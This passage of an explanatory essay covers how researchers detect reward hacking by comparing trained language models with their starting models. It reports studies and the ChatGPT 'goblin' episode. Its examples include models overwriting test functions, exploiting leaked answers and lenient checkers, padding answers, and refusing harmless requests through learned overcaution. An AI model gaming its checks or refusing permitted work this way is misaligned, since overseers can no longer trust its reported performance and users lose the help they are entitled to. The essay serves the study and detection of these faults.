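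**Authors deleting telltale words.** Researchers began to publicize "delve" as a sign of ChatGPT in the spring of 2024. Geng and Trotta's *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that its use in preprint abstracts peaked between January and March of that year and then fell. They suspect that people kept using chatbots but avoided the best-known words. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) also found that "delve" declined in 2025 while "underscore" continued to rise.

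Avoidance is a serious problem for an estimate based on a few famous words, but less so for one based on hundreds. Of the 14,484 words examined in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), 796 surged after 2022 and only 71 rose and then dropped. But *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) found many more such reversals among style words in computer science abstracts from 2022 to 2025 than in any of the eight preceding three-year periods.

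*Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models have largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate", so the same reversals could occur even if no one were avoiding those words. The words a model uses unusually often can depend on details of its training. For example, a reward used in training led ChatGPT to use the word "goblin" often.

Lee tested this explanation by having several models write Korean abstracts. A verb meaning "contribute" appeared in 77% of abstracts by a 2024 OpenAI model and 72% by a Korean model from the same year, but in only 5 or 6% by OpenAI's 2026 models. In real abstracts, the verb fell from 11.9% in 2025 to 7.8% in 2026. A change of models could therefore explain the decline even if nobody had deleted the word. "Structural" fits this explanation less well, because it rose to 15% of real abstracts but none of the models used it in more than 6%. People may have adopted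 the word themselves, or Lee may not have tested the models or prompts that produce it.

New models also make the mixture estimator's AI frequencies out of date. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of US research grants, still takes these frequencies from GPT-3.5, the model generation behind the original ChatGPT. Researchers can update them by generating new AI text, but they can't collect a new sample of human writing from before 2022.

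### How well the estimates are aging

The lower bounds have held up well so far, because the surplus in Lee's data is several times the error in placebo years. But they depend on the assumption that little of the surplus comes from people adopting chatbot words themselves. Topaz and Bahl object more generally that a shift in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how many papers involved AI.

That objection is stronger against estimates of the exact share. On the same Korean abstracts for 2026, Lee's lower bound was 33.0%, while Holzwarth and colleagues' method gave 72.1%. Lee also estimated the share from the word frequencies in the test abstracts, assuming that authors have chatbots draft abstracts in the same way. This gave 77 to 97%, with margins of error running from 58% to over 100%, an impossible share.

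Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that extending the old trend becomes "more tenuous" with time. They are reassured by surveys, including one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025 in which over 70% of respondents said they used AI for writing assistance. Surveys are useful support because they don't depend on word choice, although people who answer surveys about AI may be unusually keen on it. Most biomedical papers now probably involve some AI assistance, but this evidence doesn't establish that the share is 89% rather than, say, 75%.

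A recent sample of human writing would correct the baseline for both new topics and borrowed words. But researchers would have to know which recent papers were written without AI, and authors rarely disclose whether they used it. Liang and colleagues read 200 random computer science papers from February 2024 and found only two whose authors disclosed using a language model to help with the writing.

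## A trained language model compared with its starting model

Developers of a language model trained with reinforcement learning can run their copy of the starting model at any time, on the same prompts as the trained model. This baseline therefore doesn't become outdated the way a collection of papers from before ChatGPT does.

Comparing a trained model with its starting model removes most of the nuisance terms that complicated the comparison of the insurance offices. The same software can score both sets of answers, and the starting model's weights stay fixed, so its behavior doesn't drift. Any remaining difference comes from the training or from chance. MedPAC can't draw nearly so strong a conclusion about the difference between private plans and traditional Medicare.

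Comparing a trained model with its starting model leaves little confounding, so the main difficulty is separating gaming from genuine improvement. A model rewarded for passing software tests may write better programs, find ways to fool the tests, or both, and the gap between the two models' test scores combines these effects.

### How far the outputs have moved

The usual measure of the difference between the two models' outputs is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained model gives answer $y$ to a prompt, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability, then

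$$\text{KL}=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The ratio is how many times more likely training has made each answer, and the formula averages the logarithm of this ratio over the trained model's answers. The divergence is 0 when the two models are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

For the insurance clerks, who chose the better-paid reading 54% of the time instead of 50%, the divergence per decision is

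$$0.54\ln\frac{0.54}{0.50}+0.46\ln\frac{0.46}{0.50}\approx 0.0032 \text{ nats}.$$

The divergence for one decision is tiny, but the divergences of independent decisions add up, so 10,000 decisions give 32 nats. Taken together, the bonus office's decisions are therefore typically about $e^{32}$ (nearly 80 trillion) times as probable at a rate of 54% as at 50%.

The simplest way to optimize for a reward model involves no training at all. The starting model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. For this best-of-$n$ selection, the divergence from the starting model is

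$$\text{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $n=64$, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats.

The formula follows from how highly the winning answer ranks. Each possible answer has a position $u$ between 0 and 1, assigned by score so that the starting model's answers are spread evenly over the range. The best of $n$ answers has density $nu^{n-1}$ at position $u$, so selection makes an answer there $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as it was under the starting model. The average of $\ln u$ over winning answers is $-1/n$, so the average logarithm of this ratio is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

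### Quality that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how quality changes as a model moves away from its starting point. The study used OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which are now very old, but later researchers still build on its design. Human judgments would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models to predict the labels. They then optimized a language model for a smaller reward model's score and tracked the 6-billion-parameter model's score as a held-out measure.

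Both scores rose at first. Eventually the large model's score began to fall, while the smaller one's continued to climb. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting model's quality counts as 0, the curves for true quality were close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on such things as the size of the reward model. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ curve using values of $n$ up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it successfully up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

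Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ in the best-of-$n$ curve. Quality peaks at $d=2$, a divergence of 4 nats, and returns to the starting model's level at $d=4$, or 16 nats. Quality always returns to that level at four times the peak's divergence on this curve, and at about 7.4 times on the reinforcement learning curve.

Random error in the reward model isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing high-scoring answers then selects equally for quality and noise, so quality rises half as much as the score but never declines. A later theoretical paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, suggests another cause. It shows that a reward model can have a low error on its own data and still produce a poor result, mainly because optimization changes which answers the language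 model gives.

Gao and colleagues warn against comparing different methods by their KL divergence from the starting model, so a distance in nats that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-$n$ selection did for a similar change in quality. Some changes to a model can also increase this distance without affecting either score, while a very small, well-aimed shift can change its behavior substantially. Penalizing KL divergence during training acted much like stopping the training early, and didn't improve the quality available at a given distance.

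In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied programs that controlled simulated road traffic and other systems. More capable programs often scored higher on the proxy reward and lower on the true one, sometimes after a sudden change in behavior. The researchers proposed detecting misaligned programs by comparing them with a trusted one and looking for anomalies.

Someone still has to judge whether an anomaly is good or bad. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use some of the same simulations to collect preferences between runs of the optimized program and runs of a reference program. They use these preferences to correct the proxy reward, mainly by lowering it where it was too high. The reference program doesn't have to be very good, because it only provides a contrast that makes the optimized program's bad behavior visible.

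### When a good proxy stops working

Laidlaw and colleagues define a model as reward hacking only if optimizing a reasonable proxy leaves it with less true reward than the starting model earned. On the invented best-of-$n$ curve, quality begins to fall at 4 nats, but the model doesn't meet this definition until 16 nats, when it has lost everything it gained. A developer would want to know about the decline well before then.

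Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the change in true reward. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards across the starting model's behavior, which is above zero for any reasonable proxy. If $\Delta R$ is the change in true reward, $\Delta\tilde R$ is the change in the proxy, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under the starting model, then

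$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R}\;\geq\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from the starting model:

$$\chi^2=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1\right)^2.$$

It appears when we split the standardized proxy into $r$ times the standardized true reward plus an error. Under the starting model, the error averages zero, has variance $1-r^2$ and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Training can raise the proxy by raising either part. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain from the error is at most the standard deviation of the error, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, times the typical size of training's changes to the probabilities of different answers, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Subtracting this maximum from the proxy's gain and dividing by $r$ gives the limit.

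KL divergence can't replace chi-squared divergence here, because it can stay small even when rare answers become much more common. Suppose the starting model uses some trick in one answer in a million, and the trained model uses it in one in a hundred. The KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100. If the reward model badly overrates that trick, the starting model's answers would barely reveal it, because the trick is too rare to affect $r$ much.

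The guarantee weakens quickly as $n$ grows in best-of-$n$ selection, which has a chi-squared divergence of $n^2/(2n-1)-1$. The table assumes normally distributed proxy scores for a single prompt and a correlation of 0.9. Both gains are in standard deviations.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
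| 4 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.3 | 1.77 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 31 | 2.34 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 3.24 | −7.2 |

Quality may still improve when the guarantee is negative. If the proxy and true rewards followed a joint normal distribution, choosing the answer with the highest proxy reward out of 1,000 would raise the expected true reward by about 2.9 standard deviations. But a correlation measured on ordinary answers provides little information about the top one in a thousand, so the formula has to allow for the possibility that those answers are very poor.

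Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on both divergences in five settings, including language model training. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for three of these settings. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Language model | Traffic control | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Optimized for the proxy, no penalty | 9.16 | −57.38 | −599.0 |
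| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | 16.94 | −1.15 | −47.6 |

The first two rows are strong evidence that optimizing a reasonable proxy can leave a model far worse than its starting point. The evidence that chi-squared is the better penalty is weaker for language models, because the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between runs with a KL penalty. The researchers also report each penalty at the strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer normally can't observe the true reward.

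The glucose result matters when comparing two models that act over many steps. The program controlled a simulated diabetes patient's insulin, and the proxy put too much weight on the insulin's cost. The optimized program could give slightly less insulin at each step, so its individual choices looked much like the starting policy's while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Comparing single actions would therefore show only a small difference, even though the difference in glucose levels was very large. The chi-squared penalty in the last row takes those levels into account.

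### Answers unlike any the starting model gives

A developer might want to know how many of a model's answers are unusual, rather than a single distance for the whole model. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, count the unusual answers with a reward model called InfoRM. It is trained to compress each answer into a set of numbers, keeping the information that helps predict human preferences and discarding the rest.

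The starting model has been fine-tuned on example conversations. Miao and colleagues run its answers through InfoRM and calculate the average and spread of the numbers it produces. For each answer from the trained model, they then calculate the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the answer lies from that average, allowing for how much the starting model's answers vary in each direction. If the starting model's numbers are normally distributed, a standard table gives the probability of a distance at least that large. An answer counts as an outlier if this probability is below 1%, and the share of outliers indicates how severe the reward hacking is.

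About 1% of the starting model's own answers should be outliers by chance. If 15% of 1,000 answers from the trained model are outliers, that is 150 instead of the expected 10 or so. When the standard reward model supplied the reward in tests on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Most of the answers that GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking were outliers.

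The method depends on InfoRM's compression. In an ordinary reward model, the outliers were more scattered and didn't reliably correspond to hacking. The expected 1% outlier rate is also approximate, because Miao and colleagues discard the starting model's most extreme answers before measuring the spread. This makes the spread look smaller, so more ordinary answers could count as outliers. Counting outliers in a fresh sample from the starting model would give a safer baseline.

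GPT-4 checked for conspicuous faults such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetitive or padded text. A mild lean across many answers would be much harder to find this way. Suppose training shifts every answer by 0.3 standard deviations in one direction, and the outlier test measures only that direction. The share of outliers rises from 1% to about 1.3%, which could easily be chance in a sample of 1,000. But with 1,000 answers from each model, the difference between the two averages is 6.7 standard errors. The clerks' bias was also a mild lean across many cases, so a developer should compare the averages as well as count the outliers.

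### Working out what the training rewarded

An outlier test doesn't reveal what has changed. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to recover the reward itself by comparing the two models' answers. In theory, training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ changes the probability of each answer according to

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\text{constant}.$$

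If training made one answer five times as likely and another half as likely, the first must have received $\beta\ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, more reward than the second.

Beigi and colleagues train a scoring model instead of calculating these ratios directly. Each training example is a set of five answers to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the starting model. The scoring model learns to give the trained model's answer the highest score, and its scores serve as the reconstructed reward. This requires only answers from the two models, not the original reward model or the training records.

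The method was tested on five known reward models. The reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones and ordered 84% to 88% of pairs of answers the same way. New models trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons against the originals, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The best correlation required about 50,000 pairs of answers, but with 5,000 it was still 0.79.

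The next step is to break the reconstructed reward into features that a person can interpret. Beigi and colleagues mark a feature as suspicious if it adds reward and contributes at least two standard deviations more than usual in known examples of hacking. They found 22 such features in a model that favored long answers, in groups including needless elaboration, restatement and unnecessary caveats. They found 19 in an overcautious model, including stock refusals and hedging.

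The suspicious part of the reward identified hacked answers fairly well. A random hacked answer got a higher score than a random clean one 86% to 91% of the time in three settings, compared with 68% to 72% for the original proxy reward. (This percentage is called the AUROC, and guessing would give 50%.)

The researchers found better evidence that these features represent gaming when they trained against them. In one setting, the held-out measure of quality rose from 3.52 to 4.38. In another, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the model still refused about as many harmful requests. If the features had represented genuine quality, penalizing them should have made the answers worse.

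Comparing the two models shows only what training encouraged. Identifying some of that behavior as gaming relies on about 100 to 500 known examples of hacking, so the method is of limited use against a kind of hacking that nobody has noticed yet.

Even an imperfect detector becomes more useful with the starting model as a baseline. Suppose a detector flags 70% of hacked answers and 10% of clean ones, and the starting model never hacks. If the trained model hacks in 2% of 10,000 answers, the detector flags 140 of its 200 hacked answers and 980 of its 9,800 clean ones. Only one flag in eight is correct, so the detector is a poor basis for condemning any particular answer. But it flags 11.2% of the trained model's answers and 10% of the starting model's, and

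$$\frac{11.2-10}{70-10}=2\%$$

recovers the true share. (This is the formula for the share of AI-assisted papers again.) The gap is about 2.8 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The calculation does assume that training hasn't changed how often the detector flags clean answers. If honest answers became longer and the false alarm rate rose from 10% to 11%, the estimate would nearly double.

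### Reaching the answer too early

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have another model read it for signs of cheating. This check fails when the written reasoning looks honest but the answer came from a shortcut. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of the reasoning the model needed to reach its answer.

To compute a TRACE score, researchers cut off a model's reasoning at various points, make it answer immediately, and record the average reward at each point. The score is the area under the curve of average reward against the fraction of reasoning completed, so a high score means that most of the reasoning was unnecessary. Suppose an honest model earns average rewards of 0.1, 0.15, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. Its score is 0.36. A model that copies a leaked answer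 might earn 0.9, 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 and 1.0 at the same points, for a score of 0.94.

Wang and colleagues use the starting model's average score as a threshold and classify any answer that scores above it as hacking. They assume that the starting model doesn't hack. They argue that its average reflects the effort needed for fairly easy problems, and that a trained model should need more of its reasoning to solve harder ones.

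In one experiment, they trained a model on math problems with the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. In other experiments, the automatic checker accepted any negative number as correct. To find out which answers were hacks, they gave the model a wrong hint or removed the fault in the checker, and looked for answers that no longer earned the reward.

The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of hacks that a test finds with the share of flagged cases that are hacks. In math with leaked answers, TRACE's F1 score came close to 1.0, while that of a much larger model reading the reasoning leveled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1. TRACE also scored above 0.8 when only about a quarter of the math problems had leaked answers.

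With these loopholes, honest and hacked answers formed two clearly separate groups. When the groups overlap, an average is a risky threshold because many of the starting model's own answers will score above it. TRACE also doesn't work if a model writes no reasoning, which happened with one of the smaller models. Some training may lead a model to keep writing after it has reached an honest answer, which raises the score without any hacking. Wang and colleagues suggest checking for this by comparing both models on problems known to have no loophole.

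If the starting model already hacks, its average is higher and the test misses more cases. This problem, called baseline contamination, would affect any of these comparisons. For example, if the starting model hacks in 5% of its answers and the trained model in 8%, the 3-point gap correctly measures how much hacking training added but understates the trained model's total rate.

### Gaming and skill at the same distance

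Suppose training raises the share of a model's answers that solve a problem correctly from 10% to 40%. If the two models otherwise behave alike, the KL divergence is

$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9}\approx0.31\text{ nats}.$$

If training instead raises the share of answers that open with flattery from 10% to 40%, the divergence is also 0.31 nats. The divergence alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned something useful or has only learned to get higher scores from the reward model.

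Wang and colleagues trained some models on problems with loopholes and others on the same task without loopholes. KL divergence and reasoning length rose similarly in both groups. The TRACE score rose sharply in the models that were hacking and stayed flat in the others.

A model trained without the loophole is a better reference than the starting model for this purpose, because it has gained skill from the same kind of training. The difference between the two trained models comes mostly from the loophole. But somebody has to know about the loophole to remove it, and a second training run may be expensive.

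The alternative is to measure true performance with a held-out measure. For programming, this can be a set of tests that the model never sees. Suppose the starting model earns the reward on 40% of tasks and truly completes 38%, while the trained model earns it on 70% and truly completes 55%. The reward rate has risen by 30 percentage points and the true completion rate by 17. The trained model is clearly better overall, but its undeserved rewards have risen from 2% of tasks to 15%.

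Human approval is a questionable held-out measure, because training can make mistakes harder to notice. In 2024 Wen and colleagues found that human raters accepted a model's wrong answers more often after it had trained on human feedback. If raters miss more mistakes in the trained model's answers than in the starting model's, the comparison will overstate how much training improved the answers.

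### A starting rate doesn't predict when hacking takes over

Developers might also hope to use the starting model to predict how soon hacking will emerge in training. A model that almost never hacks at the start might take a long time to learn. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tested this with 325 training runs on programming problems, using two small Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the model could earn full reward by supplying its own version of the function that tested its code. They recorded the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers hack.

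A higher hacking rate before training didn't necessarily mean an earlier onset. For the same starting model, the time of onset could also vary widely with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled for each problem. It varied even between runs with identical settings.

The starting rate may be a poor guide to the rate after training. In an earlier experiment with almost the same set-up, the 4-billion-parameter model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers before training. After training, it hacked successfully in 79%, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but also tried to replace the test. The same model trained without the loophole stayed near 0%.

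Part of the reason is that training can reinforce a trick only after the model has happened to use it. With 16 problems per step and 16 answers to each, an attempt rate of 0.09% gives about a 21% chance of seeing at least one attempt in the first step. With 64 answers per problem, the same starting model has about a 60% chance. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more answers could make the hacking start earlier. Putting the easy problems first could also make it start earlier, possibly because correct answers are then scarce late in training and compete less with the hacks.

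The simulator SimHack combines the starting model's behavior with results from other training runs. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, and estimates how a reward for an answer to one problem changes behavior on others. After learning from ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the median onset for the larger model under eight new sets of training conditions with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for predictions based on five actual runs under each set of conditions. The rank correlation between SimHack's predictions and the true order was 0.85.

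In one of the eight cases, both methods have an error of exactly zero, which makes the average error look slightly better than it should. The errors are probably zero because hacking never took over before training ended, and such runs count as reaching onset at the last step. Without that case, SimHack's average error is about 12.9%, still much lower than the other method's.

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack's predictions to choose four new orderings of the problems, then trained real models on them. Hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings, and accuracy before that point was slightly higher.

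A comparison with the starting model can give very different results at different points in training. The hacking rate may be close to zero at one checkpoint and above 50% some steps later, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison throughout training. SimHack could suggest when to look most closely, but so far its predictions cover only two small models, problems from the same pool as the earlier runs, and kinds of hacking that the researchers already knew how to detect.

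## ChatGPT's goblins: tracing a habit to its reward

Unlike Deng and colleagues, OpenAI did not know which trick its model might learn or how the reward encouraged it when ChatGPT began to mention goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how its staff traced this odd habit in a finished product back to the reward responsible.

The goblins appeared in metaphors, and a single goblin could be harmless or even charming. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was strangely overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

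With GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and staff noticed where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" had a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) telling the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each setting's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives

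$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx\frac{26.7}{0.342}\approx 78,$$

so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in all the others.

### Checking the reward itself

The rise after GPT-5.1 is weak evidence about the cause, because a new release changes many things at once and users' interests change too. A popular new fantasy game could have had the same effect. Comparing personalities over the same period is better because, as OpenAI points out, a general trend should have spread more evenly across them. But people who choose a nerdy personality may ask about fantasy games more often, and the prompt's request for playful language could produce goblins even without a reward for them. A ratio of 78 is far too large to be chance, but in principle the users and the prompt could account for all of it.

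OpenAI's staff suspected the training that teaches the model to follow personality instructions. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning, comparing those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately, because it tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

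That result is much better evidence of a cause than the earlier comparisons, which could only show where goblins were common. Both sets of answers were for the same tasks, so differences between users can't explain why one set scored higher. And because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, the scoring difference found in the audit would make goblins more common.

Even a slight preference for goblins in the reward could have produced the habit. Suppose 0.5% of answers mention a goblin and score 0.1 points higher on average, and the KL penalty has a strength of 0.05. By the formula Beigi and colleagues used to reconstruct rewards, training would multiply the odds of a goblin by $e^{0.1/0.05}$, or about 7.4, and raise the share to about 3.6%.

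The 76.2% figure implies at least 21 datasets, since 16 out of 21 rounds to it and no smaller number of datasets can produce it. If the datasets were independent and the reward were equally likely to favor or disfavor creatures in each, 16 or more of 21 would favor them by chance about once in 75 tries. Checking many rewards would make such a coincidence more likely, but staff already suspected the personality training before they looked.

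The audit doesn't show how much of the increase came from this reward. Measuring that would take a second training run without the reward. OpenAI later removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data, so a decline in later models could be due to either change or both.

### The habit spreads to unrewarded settings

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But when staff tracked answers with and without the prompt during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion in both. The following invented numbers show why this is a problem for using the answers without the prompt as a reference population.

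| Goblin mentions per 10,000 answers | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| With the Nerdy prompt | 100 | 400 |
| Without it | 2 | 8 |
| Ratio | 50 | 50 |

Suppose the reward caused the whole increase. A researcher who used the unrewarded answers to correct for drift would see a fourfold rise in both rows and conclude that the reward had no effect. Subtracting the increases instead of dividing them would give 300 − 6 = 294, which is close to the true 300. But this would treat the 6 as drift, and that small increase adds up because most of ChatGPT's responses come from outside Nerdy. In a million responses, with Nerdy at its real share of 2.5%, the reward would add 750 mentions in Nerdy and 585 elsewhere.

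The ratio was much less stable between public releases. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% in Nerdy, 737% in "Quirky", 265% in "Friendly" and 64% in the default personality, but fell in "Efficient" and "Professional". Mentions became about 40 times as common in Nerdy but only 1.6 times as common in the default personality, so comparing the two would still have revealed most of the change. The patterns may differ because public releases differ in more ways than two checkpoints of one training run do.

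OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. Retiring Nerdy removed the prompt that brought out the habit most strongly, but the model had still learned the habit.

Later models could also learn the habit from earlier ones. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given text. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with suspiciously many raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet goblin mentions rose again from GPT-5.4.

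The public first learned of the habit through OpenAI's stopgap, an instruction telling GPT-5.5 never to mention goblins or various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. People found it when OpenAI published the code for a version of Codex. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the same prompt.

GPT-5.5's starting model may also be a contaminated baseline, if it learned the habit from recycled answers before reinforcement learning began. A clean baseline would have to predate the first use of the reward, and OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

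Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, deliberately produced a similar spread. They fine-tuned small models on answers containing "Goblin" under a single system prompt, then tested them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers with that prompt and 39.4% with others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the gap widened to about 62 percentage points. The researchers argue that a habit spreads further when the training prompt elicits something close to the model's default persona, because training then changes behavior that all the prompts share.

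That seems to suggest a habit learned under a Nerdy prompt should stay there, but the two studies measure spread differently. In the invented table, the habit becomes four times as common without the Nerdy prompt, and the gap between its rates with and without the prompt still grows from about 1 percentage point to 4. Zhao and colleagues would count this as a habit tied more closely to its prompt, while OpenAI's proportional measure shows the habit growing equally with and without it.

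Earlier training can also affect the gap. When Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit first with no system prompt and then again with another prompt, the gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. OpenAI's reuse of answers containing goblins may have had a similar effect.

Contamination can be even worse with serious reward hacking. In another of their experiments, Qwen3-4B trained on programming problems where it could replace the test function, as in Deng and colleagues' runs. After reinforcement learning with a prompt describing a programmer, it cheated in 49.8% of answers with that prompt and 53.6% with a prompt that forbade cheating. Comparing the two prompts would suggest that training had no effect or slightly reduced cheating. The starting model, which never cheated, was the only useful reference.

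Zhao and colleagues largely prevented the spread by penalizing changes in the model's answers under its default prompt. In the goblin experiment, Qwen3-4B still mentioned goblins in 61.0% of answers with the training prompt, but in only 4.5% with other prompts. In the programming experiment, the penalty reduced cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt. Accuracy with the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% without the penalty and 38.0% before training.

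### Gaming or a misdirected reward

Within the Nerdy personality, a goblin metaphor may be a genuine response to the prompt's request for playful language. It would be gaming if the reward gave an answer with a goblin a higher score than an equally playful answer without one. OpenAI's admission that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures" suggests that this happened. But the audit compared answers to the same task, and the ones with goblins may have been more playful. One could test this by replacing the goblin in each answer with an equally good image and scoring the answer again.

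Repetition strengthens the case for gaming. The first goblin a user sees may deserve its score, but the twentieth is no longer funny, and a reward that scores each answer separately gives both the same credit. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "linguistic reward hacking" for answers that satisfy a scoring rule's literal wording but violate its intent. A goblin in every answer would be a mild example if the rule asked for playfulness.

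Outside Nerdy, the model got no reward for goblins, so a misdirected reward describes its behavior there better than "gaming" does. OpenAI unintentionally taught the model a habit, which the model also applied where nobody had asked for it. The episode would not meet Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter definition of reward hacking either, since a few unwanted mentions of goblins hardly make ChatGPT worse overall than its starting model.

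### Looking for a habit with no telltale word

OpenAI could search a huge number of conversations for an exact word, then look up the scores that answers with that word had received. People outside the company could only do the search, and only on a small scale. The blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* used ten answers per prompt. When five GPT models were asked what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, only 2 of 100 answers mentioned goblins, and neither came from the newer models. The post concluded that the evidence was against human feedback training as the cause, and added a link to OpenAI's explanation when it appeared.

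Ten answers are far too few to detect a change in how often a model uses a rare word. Suppose a word appears in one response in 1,000 and then becomes 175% more common. Ten responses at the new rate would have less than a 3% chance of containing it. Detecting the increase at two standard errors would take about 4,900 responses from each model. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, had enough traffic to confirm that GPT models were using more creature words. But its counts couldn't show why, and people's guesses at the time ranged from heavy training on code to human raters who liked goblins.

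If the habit were subtle flattery, the only way to find it might be a detector that catches 70% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of other responses. For the same increase, from 0.1% to 0.275% of responses, the share of flagged responses would rise only from 10.06% to 10.17%. Reaching two standard errors would take about 660,000 responses from each model, about 135 times as many as detecting a word would take. A rise in the detector's false alarm rate from 10% to 10.1% would produce almost the same change. If flattery were common and rose from 10% to 27.5% of responses, about 120 responses from each model would be enough.

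These calculations assume that somebody already suspects flattery. If nobody knows what to look for, one option is to test the reward first. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models. They found continuing problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, as well as biases toward the style of particular models and the order of answers. Most of these problems would not show up in word counts.

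Other researchers have automated the search. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model repeatedly propose and refine possible biases, and found that a leading open-weight reward model often favored answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six suspected biases from just 50 pairs of scored answers, including a preference for prestigious language and for uncertainty expressed in numbers. *UNMASK* (2026) searches preference data for features that distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones. In one part of a standard benchmark, length and formatting dominated, and nine of its ten strongest features weren't words.

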